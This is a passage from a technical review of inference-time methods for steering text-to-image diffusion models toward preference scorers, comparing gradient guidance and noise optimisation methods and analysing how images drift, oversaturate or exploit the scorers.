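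These methods set the weight quite differently. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) uses universal guidance with a weight of 30 for the aesthetic predictor and 150 for PickScore. These weights are meaningful only relative to each scorer's scale, and *VaLoP* notes that practitioners tune the weight for each scorer.

FreeDoM reduces the need for tuning by tying the scorer's push to the prompt's. Most text-to-image samplers already use classifier-free guidance, which runs the generator with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. If $g$ is the scorer's gradient, $c$ the strength of classifier-free guidance and $s$ the user's setting, FreeDoM multiplies $g$ by

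$$\frac{s\,c\,\lVert \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t, \text{prompt}) - \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t) \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Goyal and colleagues found that settings between 0.2 and 0.6 worked for different scorers. However, the size of the guidance step no longer depends on how steep the scorer is. In the tilted distribution, a scorer that gives two images nearly equal scores hardly changes their relative odds. FreeDoM's rule gives that scorer's gradient the same length as the gradient of a scorer that rates the two images very differently, so the setting no longer corresponds to any fixed $w$.

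Several later papers attribute poor results to the denoised estimate. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) argue that the estimate is inaccurate at high noise and gives misaligned gradients. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) add that a scorer may not have been trained on such blurry images, which makes its gradients unstable and the weight hard to choose. Tang and colleagues report that loss-guided diffusion performed poorly with the aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 and PickScore, and argue that these scorers' gradients cannot be estimated without generating the complete image. This is too strong as a general claim, since other methods that use the denoised estimate do raise these scores. All three groups were also promoting alternatives that optimise against the finished image.

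Most methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the guided step and try to make it more reliable. Goyal and colleagues' UniCoDe runs four candidates side by side. Every few steps, it applies the scorer's gradient to each, scores their denoised estimates, and favours the higher-scoring ones when choosing which to continue. *RewardFlow* (2026) combines the gradients of several scorers, with weights that change during generation, and adds a term that keeps the picture close to its starting point. *VaLoP* aims to follow the gradient of the average final score, so it still makes the first of the two approximations.

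### What the generator holds in place

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, 2024) treat guidance as an optimisation problem and ask what stops it from destroying the picture. They assume the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, like a flat sheet in a room. Real images are more complicated, but they also fill only a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays.

They first consider applying the scorer's gradient at the noisy array itself, without the denoised estimate. If the gradient points straight out of the sheet, the generated samples leave the sheet too, by an amount that does not shrink to zero. With the gradient taken through the denoised estimate, the guidance always stays within the sheet. The covariance gives the reason, since the possible clean images do not vary at all in directions that leave the sheet. (MPGD gives up this protection, and in its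 place can project images back with an autoencoder.)

Their guidance aims for a chosen target score $y$ instead of tilting by a fixed weight, and pushes harder the further the predicted score is from the target. For Gaussian data and a linear scorer, they prove that it has the exact form. They then repeat the whole generation many times, recomputing the scorer's gradient at the average output of the previous round. For a concave, smooth scorer $f$ and a generator with a linear network, the average output converges to the point that maximises

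$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert x - \bar{\mu} \rVert^2_{\bar{\Sigma}^{-1}}$$

within the sheet. Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of the training data, and the subscript means that the penalty measures distance relative to the data's own spread, so it is heaviest in directions where the training images hardly vary. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed a constant $L$ that measures how sharply the scorer curves. Guo, Yuan and colleagues conclude that guidance alone cannot reach the scorer's true maximum, and that getting there requires retraining the generator on its own outputs.

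This protects against noise-like garbage, but much less against a bad scorer. For a linear scorer, $L$ is zero, so the pull towards the data can be as weak as the user likes. In the one-dimensional example, the penalised objective is $x - \lambda x^2/2$, which has its maximum at $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/6$, the maximum is at 6, the same harmful output as before. That output is still on the sheet, because the sheet in this example contains every number.

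### What stronger guidance does to real images

Guo, Yuan and colleagues also tested their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. As the score rose over successive rounds, the images changed from realistic photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylised pictures. Setting a higher target, which acts as stronger guidance, led to a higher final score. However, the pictures compare different rounds rather than different guidance strengths.

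The researchers made a synthetic scorer for this test by replacing the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with random numbers. Its score measures nothing anyone wants, so there was no reason to expect the images to improve, and the experiment cannot show at what point a useful scorer becomes harmful. It does show that steadily guiding a generator with a neural network's features can make its images less like photographs. A preference scorer might have the same effect, or might not, because people's choices shaped its features.

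Goyal and colleagues tested real scorers, also with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated ten images per prompt, using 51 animal prompts to target the aesthetic predictor and 50 more complex prompts to target PickScore. For comparison, they ran CoDe, which uses no gradients and only selects among candidates during generation. The table gives results relative to unguided generation, which is set to 1. Distance is CMMD, which uses CLIP features to measure how far a set of images has moved from the unmodified generator's images. Prompt match is the CLIP score.

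| | Aesthetic score | Distance | Prompt match | PickScore | Distance | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe, 40 candidates | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.003 | 1.107 | 1.61 | 1.016 |
| MPGD | 1.15 | 2.33 | 0.990 | 1.029 | 1.57 | 1.003 |
| FreeDoM | 1.27 | 3.14 | 0.983 | 1.044 | 1.52 | 1.007 |
| Universal guidance | 1.26 | 3.67 | 0.968 | 1.042 | 1.97 | 1.006 |
| UniCoDe | 1.61 | 3.12 | 1.003 | 1.118 | 1.44 | 1.015 |

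With the aesthetic predictor, all three older gradient methods made the images match their prompts less well, as one would expect from a scorer that never receives the prompt. With PickScore the match improved slightly, but the CLIP score used to measure it is hardly an independent check, because PickScore is itself a fine-tuned CLIP.

FreeDoM and universal guidance raised the aesthetic score almost equally, but universal guidance lost nearly twice as much prompt match. Its FID, a distance that uses features from a different network, also worsened more, rising by 74% against 18% for FreeDoM. A user who compared only the aesthetic scores would have missed these differences. When Dou and colleagues used both methods to copy the style of a reference picture, FreeDoM came much closer to the style, with a loss of 464 against 791, but this time it had the lower CLIP score, 27.0 against 28.5.

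Nearly all of UniCoDe's 61% gain in the table comes from the scorer's gradient, since selecting among four candidates without gradients gained only 8%. For an image that started at 5 on the predictor's scale of 1 to 10, a 61% rise would mean a score of about 8. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is not reward hacking, because the prompt match held up and the sample images look good. Those two points don't rule it out, because a picture of an animal can match its prompt and still have drifted towards one glossy look. The study also did not ask people to rate the images or check them with a held-out preference scorer.

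The paper's experiments on guidance strength give some reason for doubt. With PickScore as the target, Goyal and colleagues varied how often UniCoDe applies the gradient. Applying it more often raised the score substantially but also moved the images further from the generator's ordinary output, which they describe as reward hacking. For the older gradient methods, they varied the guidance weight or the number of repeats per step. UniCoDe reached higher PickScores than these methods at the same distance from the ordinary output, so it improves the trade-off between score and drift but does not remove it.

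They also combined the two scorers, fixing the aesthetic predictor's weight at 1 and varying PickScore's. A PickScore weight of 150 balanced the two, and at 1,000 PickScore dominated. Adding the raw scores without weights would in effect guide with the aesthetic predictor alone.

UniCoDe applies the aesthetic predictor's gradients only in the last 60% of the denoising process, to avoid changing the layout. It applies PickScore's gradients throughout, because matching a complex prompt may require a different layout.

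Farahbakhsh and colleagues show the effect of the weight most directly, though on a different task, restoring damaged photographs of faces. Their scorer compared the result with another photograph of the same person. They kept the random noise fixed and changed only the guidance weight. The gradient mostly added fine detail, such as wrinkles and skin texture, and left the structure of the face unchanged. A weight of 1.6 caused visible artifacts and made the restoration less accurate.

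A guidance weight of about 0.5 worked best with diffusion posterior sampling. On one task, filling in a masked part of the face, guidance reduced the result's distance from the right person from 0.739 to 0.475 and hardly changed pixel accuracy. The sampler that tolerated increases in the weight best used 1,000 steps, while those with 100 or 200 developed artifacts sooner. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that more steps give the generator more chances to correct a misleading gradient.

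In this task the damaged photograph already fixes much of the picture, so guidance may have more freedom when a generator starts from a prompt alone. Still, with the same photograph and scorer, changing the random noise changed the structure of the face, which no guidance weight did.

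## Optimising the initial noise

Gradient guidance scores a guess at an unfinished image. Noise optimisation scores the finished image and then changes the noise that produced it. If $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from noise $z$ for a given prompt, the problem is

$$\max_z\; r(G(z)), \qquad \text{starting from } z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The generator's weights stay fixed. In the simplest version, each round moves the noise a small step of size $\ell$ along the gradient of the score:

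$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\, \nabla_z\, r(G(z))$$

Wallace and colleagues explain why adjusting the pixels directly, without the generator, works badly. Research on adversarial attacks has shown that tiny changes to pixels can raise a network's output without visibly changing the picture. Changes to the noise pass through the generator, which tends to turn them into changes of content.

The tilted distribution also takes a simple form here. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, write it for the noise instead of the image:

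$$p^{\star}(z) \propto \mathcal{N}(z; 0, I)\; e^{w\, r(G(z))}$$

Noise drawn from this distribution gives images from exactly the tilted distribution over images, because the extra factor depends on $z$ only through the finished image. There is no denoised estimate and no shortcut. A standard way to draw such noise is Langevin dynamics, which repeats small steps of the form

$$dz = \big(-z + w\,\nabla_z\, r(G(z))\big)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB$$

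where $dB$ is fresh random noise. The $-z$ pulls the array back towards zero and the random term spreads it out again, so without a scorer the noise would stay Gaussian. Plain gradient ascent keeps only the scorer's term.

Without the other two terms, the number of steps plays the role of the guidance weight. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the scorer returned $x$ while the true value was $x - x^2/4$. If the generator simply outputs its noise, each step adds $\ell$ to every output, so after $k$ steps the outputs follow $N(k\ell, 1)$, which is the tilted distribution at $w = k\ell$. With $\ell = 0.1$, the outputs are best on average after 20 steps. After 60 steps, they are far worse than without optimisation, even though the score is still rising.

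### Backpropagating through the whole sampler

Eyring and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues with introducing noise optimisation for guiding text-to-image models, in a method called Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL). Its main obstacle was memory, because storing the intermediate results of 50 denoising steps for backpropagation takes nearly a terabyte for a large generator.

DOODL avoids this with EDICT, a sampler that software can run exactly backwards. EDICT keeps two copies of the noisy array, $x$ and $y$, and updates each from the other:

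$$x' = a\,x + b\,\hat{\varepsilon}(y), \qquad y' = a\,y + b\,\hat{\varepsilon}(x')$$

A mixing step, which is also reversible, then keeps the copies close together. To undo the two updates, the software first recovers the old $y$ as $(y' - b\,\hat{\varepsilon}(x'))/a$, then uses it to recover the old $x$ as $(x' - b\,\hat{\varepsilon}(y))/a$. During backpropagation it reconstructs each intermediate array as needed, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

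DOODL safeguards the update by scoring 16 random crops of each image, limiting each element of the gradient to 0.001 in size, and adding a little random noise each time. It also rescales the array to its original length, because the generator rarely receives noise that is much longer or shorter than usual.

Wallace and colleagues tested DOODL on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the aesthetic predictor, setting a target score of 10, the top of the scale. They used eight simple prompts, such as a river at sunrise, with 16 random seeds each, and asked people which of two images most others would prefer visually. DOODL's image won 58% of comparisons with the unoptimised image, drew 11% and lost 31%, so the optimisation made the pictures more attractive on the whole.

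Against ordinary guidance through the denoised estimate, however, DOODL won 48% of 128 comparisons, drew 7% and lost 45%. That is about 61 wins to 58 losses, so computing the gradient on the finished image brought no clear benefit here. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to vivid colours and contrast, which an approximate gradient can produce just as well. They also admit that DOODL was more likely than guidance to warp objects.

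The exact gradient helped more when the target concerned content. On unusual prompts collected from Reddit, with CLIP as the target scorer, people judged DOODL's images to match the prompt 6% more often than those from guidance. In another test, which aimed to put a particular dog from a photograph into a new scene, most raters accepted the result for 14% of DOODL's images and 1% of those from guidance.

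DOODL can also edit real photographs. EDICT runs the diffusion process backwards from a photograph to find noise that reproduces it, and DOODL then optimises that noise for a higher aesthetic score. For 96 photographs, five raters each judged whether the edit had both kept the content and made the image more appealing. DOODL met both criteria more often than guidance did at either of the two guidance strengths tested.

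### Optimising the noise at every step

Tang and colleagues call their method Direct Noise Optimization, or DNO. DOODL changes only the initial noise, while DNO uses a stochastic sampler and also optimises the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step:

$$\max_{x_T,\, z_1, \dots, z_T}\; r\big(G(x_T, z_1, \dots, z_T)\big)$$

Here $x_T$ is the initial noise, $T$ is the number of steps, and $z_t$ is the noise array added at step $t$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, $x_T$ and each $z_t$ contain $d = 4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers. With 50 steps, the added noise contains $T \times d$ numbers in total, about 819,000.

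Tang and colleagues prove that this larger problem has a maximum at least as high as the smaller one. The stochastic sampler can reproduce anything the deterministic sampler does, provided that it receives the right "random" arrays. The right array at each step is

$$z_t = k_t\,\hat{\varepsilon}(x_t), \qquad 0 < k_t \le 1$$

which is a scaled-down copy of the generator's own noise prediction. Every image that the deterministic sampler can produce is therefore also available to DNO, along with many others, so the best of the larger set cannot score lower.

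The argument compares the highest possible scores, which gradient ascent may not reach. In practice, the score also rose faster with the stochastic sampler, both in a two-dimensional toy problem and with the aesthetic predictor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Tang and colleagues attribute this to finer control over the generation process. The extra freedom is also a risk, because the larger space contains a lot of noise that the sampler would not normally use. For example, a random draw would almost never be a copy of the generator's own prediction.

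They also prove that each step of gradient ascent improves the average score if the step is small enough. Write $R(z)$ for $r(G(z))$, and suppose that its gradient never changes faster than a constant $L$ allows:

$$\lVert \nabla R(z) - \nabla R(z') \rVert \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert$$

A standard result then limits how much the curve can bend away from its slope over a step of $\ell\,\nabla R(z)$:

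$$R\big(z + \ell\,\nabla R(z)\big) \;\ge\; R(z) + \ell\,\lVert\nabla R(z)\rVert^2 - \tfrac{L}{2}\,\ell^2\,\lVert\nabla R(z)\rVert^2$$

Averaging over random starting points gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(z_{k+1})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(z_k)\big] + \Big(\ell - \frac{L\ell^2}{2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla R(z_k)\rVert^2$$

The bracket is positive whenever $\ell < 2/L$ and largest at $\ell = 1/L$. The average score then keeps rising until the gradient vanishes. The gradient can vanish because the scorer is flat at the current image, because small changes in the noise no longer affect the image, or because no change in the noise can move the image in a direction that raises the score.

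Tang and colleagues call the resulting distribution "improved" only in the sense that its average score is higher. In the one-dimensional example, every step satisfies the theorem, including those that make the outputs worse. The theorem also does not strictly apply to the experiments, because nobody knows $L$ for a real generator and scorer, and the experiments used Adam, which adapts its step sizes.

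The scores rise a lot. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. Each row is a separate experiment with that row's scorer as the target.

| Target scorer | Unoptimised | DNO, 1 minute | DNO, 3 minutes | DNO, 5 minutes | Best-of-$N$, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.37 | 5.75 | 7.20 | 8.59 | 6.53 |
| HPS v2 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.303 | 0.324 | 0.298 |
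| PickScore | 21.11 | 21.25 | 23.17 | 25.13 | 22.09 |

Each round of optimisation takes less compute with fewer denoising steps. With 20 steps instead of 50, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 within a minute.

The best-of-$N$ column can be used to estimate how unusual these images are. One image takes about two seconds, so ten minutes allows roughly 300 candidates. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 300 should lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, which makes one standard deviation about 0.4 points. An aesthetic score of 8.59 is then about eight standard deviations above the average, and random sampling would produce such a score less than once in a trillion images. The normal distribution may be a poor guide so far out, but these images would be very rare even if the tail were much fatter. The predictor's accuracy on ordinary images is therefore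 weak evidence of its accuracy on these, though they may still be good.

### One-step generators and four scorers

ReNO, short for Reward-based Noise Optimization, is the method Eyring and colleagues built for one-step generators. It optimises a weighted sum of four scorers, with the weights in the last column:

| Scorer | Usual range of scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −2 to 2 | 1 |
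| HPS v2.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 |
| PickScore | 20 to 30 | 0.05 |
| CLIPScore | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The weights only partly compensate for the different scales, so ImageReward has the most influence on the total. Moving from the bottom to the top of its usual range adds 4 points, compared with 1 each for HPS v2.1 and CLIPScore and 0.5 for PickScore.

To the weighted sum, ReNO adds a term that depends only on the length of the noise:

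$$K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

This is largest when the length is $\sqrt{d-1}$, about 128 for SD-Turbo, which is also the typical length of a random Gaussian array of that size. The full update is

$$g_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\nabla_z\Big[0.01\,K(z_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(z_k)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

$$v_k = 0.9\,v_{k-1} + \ell\,g_k, \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k + v_k$$

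Here $\lambda_i$ are the weights from the table, and clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.1 to that length. The vector $v_k$ carries momentum, so steps get larger when the gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction. With $\ell = 5$, the setting for 512-pixel images, a single step can move the noise by at most 0.5 at first and 5 once momentum has built up fully. ReNO takes 50 steps and returns the highest-scoring image it found.

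Eyring and colleagues avoid searching for the image with the highest possible score because they expect it to exploit the scorers. They limit the step size and the number of steps, which keeps the search fairly local, and the result usually shares many details with the first image.

They also tested each scorer alone on SD-Turbo. The first three columns of the next table measure attribute binding, which is whether each object gets the right colour, shape or texture. The last column gives the aesthetic predictor's score, which none of these runs optimised.

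| Optimised scorer | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

ImageReward alone achieves nearly all of the gain in attribute binding but slightly lowers the aesthetic score. HPS v2.1 and PickScore improve binding less but raise the aesthetic score. This fits how people labelled the training data, since ImageReward's annotators rated prompt match before ranking the images, while those for HPS v2 were told to put looks first. Combining all four scorers keeps the binding gain and recovers the aesthetic score.

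### Evidence that the images improved

ReNO optimises the noise to raise the scores from four scorers, so higher scores from them would prove little about image quality. The most direct evidence from Eyring and colleagues is a study in which Amazon Mechanical Turk raters compared pairs of images for about 1,000 prompts. Raters preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time, and to SDXL, a larger generator running 50 steps, more than 60% of the time. They preferred HyperSDXL with ReNO to Stable Diffusion 3, a proprietary system at the time, in 54% of comparisons. Raters favoured ReNO by a larger margin on looks than on prompt match.

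Scores on two benchmarks of prompt match also improved. On T2I-CompBench, which measures attribute binding, ReNO raised SD-Turbo's colour score from 0.55 to 0.78, close to DALL·E 3's 0.81. This test is not entirely independent of the target, because it uses a version of BLIP to answer questions about the image, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP.

GenEval avoids that overlap by using an object detector to check what is in the picture. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's average GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. The share of images with both requested objects rose from 51% to 82%, and the share with the right number of objects from 38% to 60%. The share with objects correctly placed relative to each other rose only from 7% to 12%. Eyring and colleagues found that quite different generators produced similar results after optimisation, and they suspect that the limit comes from how poorly the scorers assess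 composition.

They also left out one scorer at a time and checked whether its score still rose. For SD-Turbo, optimising the other three raised the average ImageReward score from 0.55 to 1.24, and 90% of images improved. Across three generators and all four scorers, between 74% and 98% of images improved on the scorer left out. HPS v2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore all use CLIP networks of the same size, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the images really improved. ImageReward's rise is stronger evidence because it uses a different network and different human judgements.

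Together these results are good evidence that moderate optimisation helps. If ReNO had only been exploiting its scorers, there would be no reason for people to prefer its images or for an object detector to find more of the requested objects in them. ImageSelect, which generates several images and keeps the best-scoring one, provides further evidence. It raised SD-Turbo's colour score to 0.72, achieving about three quarters of ReNO's gain with images that SD-Turbo makes anyway. ReNO therefore seems to find mostly images that the generator can already make but rarely does.

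The evidence depends on the scorers. When Eyring and colleagues briefly tried optimising the aesthetic predictor, the score rose but the pictures did not always look better. They suspect this is because the predictor ignores the prompt.

ReNO also works on a newer generator, FLUX-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that normally takes four steps. Eyring and colleagues optimised the noise with a single step, then generated a four-step image from the same noise. The GenEval average rose from 0.64 to 0.72, above the 0.68 of FLUX-dev, a slower model from the same family.

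### Optimising the path instead of the noise

Most strong generators still take many steps, and backpropagating through those steps is slow. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this backpropagation with a method called DTO, which treats the generator's noise predictions as free variables and optimises them instead of the initial noise.

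With the usual deterministic samplers, each step is a weighted sum of the current array and the predicted noise. Written out over all the steps, the finished latent is

$$x_0 = A\,x_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the prediction at step $t$, and $A$ and $c_t$ are constants set by the sampler. If $g$ is the gradient of the score at $x_0$, the gradient for each prediction is simply $c_t\,g$. The software never has to backpropagate through the generator.

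The same formula reveals a weakness. One gradient step changes each $\varepsilon_t$ by $\ell c_t g$ and $x_T$ by $\ell A g$, which together move the finished latent by

$$\ell\,\Big(A^2 + \sum_{t} c_t^2\Big)\,g$$

This is the same direction as adjusting the finished latent directly. The generator has not yet begun to turn the change into meaningful content.

Its contribution comes after each gradient step, when DTO runs the sampler again. At each denoising step, the generator makes a new prediction $\varepsilon'_t$ from the current array, and DTO mixes it with the optimised one:

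$$\hat{\varepsilon}_t = \varepsilon'_t + m_t\,(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon'_t)$$

The share $m_t$ of the optimised prediction starts at 0, rises to about 0.5 over the first half of the process, and is 1 after that. The generator therefore has most influence while the layout is forming. DTO repeats the cycle ten times and keeps the best-scoring image.

Without the mixing, DTO exploits its scorer severely. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the target, removing the mixing raised the target score (multiplied by 100) from 40.8 to 44.5. But ImageReward fell from 0.70 to −0.04, slightly below the score for unoptimised images, and the example image was visibly noisy.

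The next table gives the full method's results on the 400 test prompts of HPD v2. VQAScore uses a network that answers questions about images to measure how well an image matches its prompt. For the human ratings, two annotators scored 50 images per method for each generator on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | HPS v2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | VQAScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | 23.5 | 20.7 | 0.02 | 70.4 | 3.00 |
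| Best of 10 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 0.57 | 76.9 | 3.31 |
| DNO | 33.7 | 22.3 | 0.59 | 76.7 | 3.33 |
| DTO | 40.8 | 23.4 | 0.70 | 79.2 | 3.60 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3** | 29.7 | 22.3 | 1.11 | 83.9 | 4.04 |
| Best of 10 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 1.27 | 85.0 | 4.14 |
| DTO | 43.8 | 24.5 | 1.29 | 85.4 | 4.26 |

DTO does best in every column of the table, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that its gains do not come from overfitting to the scorer. The table only partly supports this. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised the target score by 14.1 points, while best-of-10 sampling raised it by 2.4. But ImageReward rose by similar amounts, 0.18 with DTO and 0.16 with best-of-10, and DTO's leads in ImageReward and VQAScore were not statistically significant. Only PickScore rose much more with DTO, and it uses the same type of network as HPS v2. The pictures probably did improve somewhat, but most of the extra target score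 came without any improvement that the more independent measures could detect.

DNO's row shows the same thing more starkly. Its target score is 6 points above that of best-of-10 sampling, while ImageReward, VQAScore and the human rating are all practically unchanged. (Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with a rival method, and 50 images cannot reveal small differences.)

The gap is wider still when CLIPScore is the target. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised CLIPScore from 29.5 to 45.6, while best-of-10 sampling raised it only to 32.0. But best-of-10 sampling raised ImageReward more, from 1.11 to 1.22, compared with 1.13 for DTO. VQAScore was higher with DTO, at 88.6 compared with 87.4 for best-of-10 sampling.

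DTO also works on larger and faster generators. With HPS v2 as the target, it raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 31.0 to 41.0 and that of a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 30.2 to 45.9. Its ImageReward lead over best-of-10 sampling was larger on the four-step model, at 1.37 to 1.29.

Zhang and colleagues also tried optimising only part of the path on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Changing only the initial noise raised the HPS v2 score to 37.5, compared with 40.8 for the full method. Changing only the predictions in the second half of the path raised it to 24.3, less than a point above the unoptimised images. At least with this method, most of the possible improvement therefore comes from the start of the process.

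### Searching without gradients

The results so far all relied on the scorer's gradient. Some useful scores have no gradient, such as whether a picture contains exactly five apples. Others are available only through a service that returns the score but not its gradient. Tang and colleagues tested three variants of DNO for these cases. The fastest generates images from slightly altered noise, estimates the scorer's gradient from the changes in score, and then backpropagates through the generator as usual.

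Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, estimate a direction from scores alone. Their method, ZeNO, makes $N$ slightly altered copies of the current noise,

$$z^{(n)} = \sqrt{0.99}\,z + \sqrt{0.01}\,\epsilon^{(n)}$$

generates an image from each, and scores them. It then averages the random changes $\epsilon^{(n)}$, weighting each by how far its image scored above or below the group's mean. The noise moves in that direction, and ZeNO rescales it to the usual length.

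Kim and colleagues also argue that exact gradients can mislead, because they may reflect a network's sensitivity to tiny changes instead of a meaningful improvement. In a toy problem with three clusters of outputs, the tilted distribution put 67% of the probability on the highest-scoring cluster. ZeNO put 70% there, but gradient updates put only 38% there because they tended to move towards the nearest cluster. The toy problem had only two dimensions, so the result may not carry over to an image model's 16,384-dimensional noise.

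Chang and Ye found that accurately estimating which direction to move the noise takes about as many images per step as the noise has numbers, far more than is practical. In their example with PickScore, errors in the estimates quickly pushed the noise to an abnormal length and ruined the image. Their method, ZeNOVA, begins by averaging scores over a wide neighbourhood of the current noise and gradually narrows it. It also updates the noise's direction and length separately, so that errors in the estimate affect the length less. They tested it on SDXL-Turbo and another distilled generator, using ImageReward, PickScore, and scorers for counting objects and rendering text.

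### Cost per image

The next table compares the time and memory each method needs for one image. Eyring and colleagues measured DOODL and ReNO on A100 graphics processors, and Zhang and colleagues measured the rest on the faster H100, so small differences between the two sets of measurements mean little.

| Method | Generator | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 20 minutes | 40 GB |
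| ReNO | SD-Turbo, 1 step | 20 seconds | 15 GB |
| ReNO | HyperSDXL, 1 step, 1024 pixels | 50 seconds | 39 GB |
| No optimisation | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 1.3 seconds | 5 GB |
| Best of 10 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 6.3 seconds | 20 GB |
| DNO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 7 minutes | 18 GB |
| DTO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 steps | 17 seconds | 11 GB |

DTO is about 26 times faster than DNO by these figures, but it still takes about 12 times as long as generating one image normally. In the same time, best-of-$N$ sampling can try 20 candidates, which raised ImageReward to 0.64, compared with 0.70 for DTO. Best-of-$N$ needs no gradients, only ordinary images from the generator. ReNO's relative slowdown is far greater because its generators need only one pass to make an unoptimised image. *NoisEasier* extends this per-image optimisation to video.

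Several groups now avoid a separate search for each image by training a network to turn random noise into noise that should score well. The generator stays frozen. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports scores that match or exceed those from per-image optimisation, with between 1/16 and 1/549 of the computation per image. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with SDXL-Turbo and a newer fast generator, SANA-Sprint.

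However, a noise network that has learned to exploit its scorer will do so for every image, much as a badly fine-tuned generator would.

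## What goes wrong in the images

Tang and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from off-distribution images, which the unmodified generator would almost never produce for the prompt. A shortcut, such as the unrequested human figures described earlier, is a feature that the scorer overrates and that some of the generator's ordinary images already have. The optimiser only has to make that feature more common.

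### The black duck

Tang and colleagues first show off-distribution failure with a toy generator whose outputs are points on a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 units from its centre. The score peaks at a point about 2 units from the centre. After 1,000 steps of optimisation, all the outputs had left the ring, whereas ideally they would have gathered on the part of it nearest that peak.

In their image example, Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and optimised the noise to increase brightness, measured as the average of all pixel values. After 50 steps, the duck had turned white. A good result would have been a black duck in bright surroundings. The score was still accurate, because the picture was brighter. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimised noise, which had become so unlike a random draw that the generator no longer handled it reliably.

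A white duck is an ordinary picture that the generator would make if prompted for one. It counts as off-distribution only because the prompt included the word "black". The boundary between on- and off-distribution is also a matter of degree, since a generator may get the colour wrong once in a few thousand tries. One rough test is whether best-of-$N$ sampling with the same prompt and a very large $N$ would produce similar images. If it would, the optimiser has found a shortcut to images the generator could already produce from that prompt.

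Tang and colleagues chose brightness because it conflicts with the prompt. When they optimised the aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 or PickScore, the noise became abnormal much more slowly than with brightness. At moderate strength, shortcuts may therefore be the more common problem with preference scorers.

### Colour, detail, content and style

Much of the evidence about which features each scorer overrates comes from fine-tuned generators. It is still relevant to guidance and noise optimisation because they follow the gradients of the same scorers.

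Oversaturated colour is the best-documented failure, and researchers connect it mainly with HPS v2. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS v2 and got vibrant backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated pictures. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates HPS v2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple and ImageReward with overexposure. *MIRA* (2025) also reports high contrast and oversaturation from noise optimisation.

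Whether a colour bias does harm depends on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used scorers to train inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture. HPS v2 favoured bright light and vivid colour, while PickScore had the opposite tendency. PickScore suited a model whose pictures were already vibrant. HPS v2 suited one whose pictures were plain, so a push towards vivid colour can improve a dull generator before it starts to do damage.

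Oversaturation is mostly a shortcut, because strong classifier-free guidance produces it without any scorer. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that most evaluation metrics give higher scores to images made this way, and that scorers trained on human preferences are especially prone to this because their training data overlap with oversaturated images. In extreme cases, colour can also take an image off-distribution, as when plain guidance with the blueness score produced a flat blue picture.

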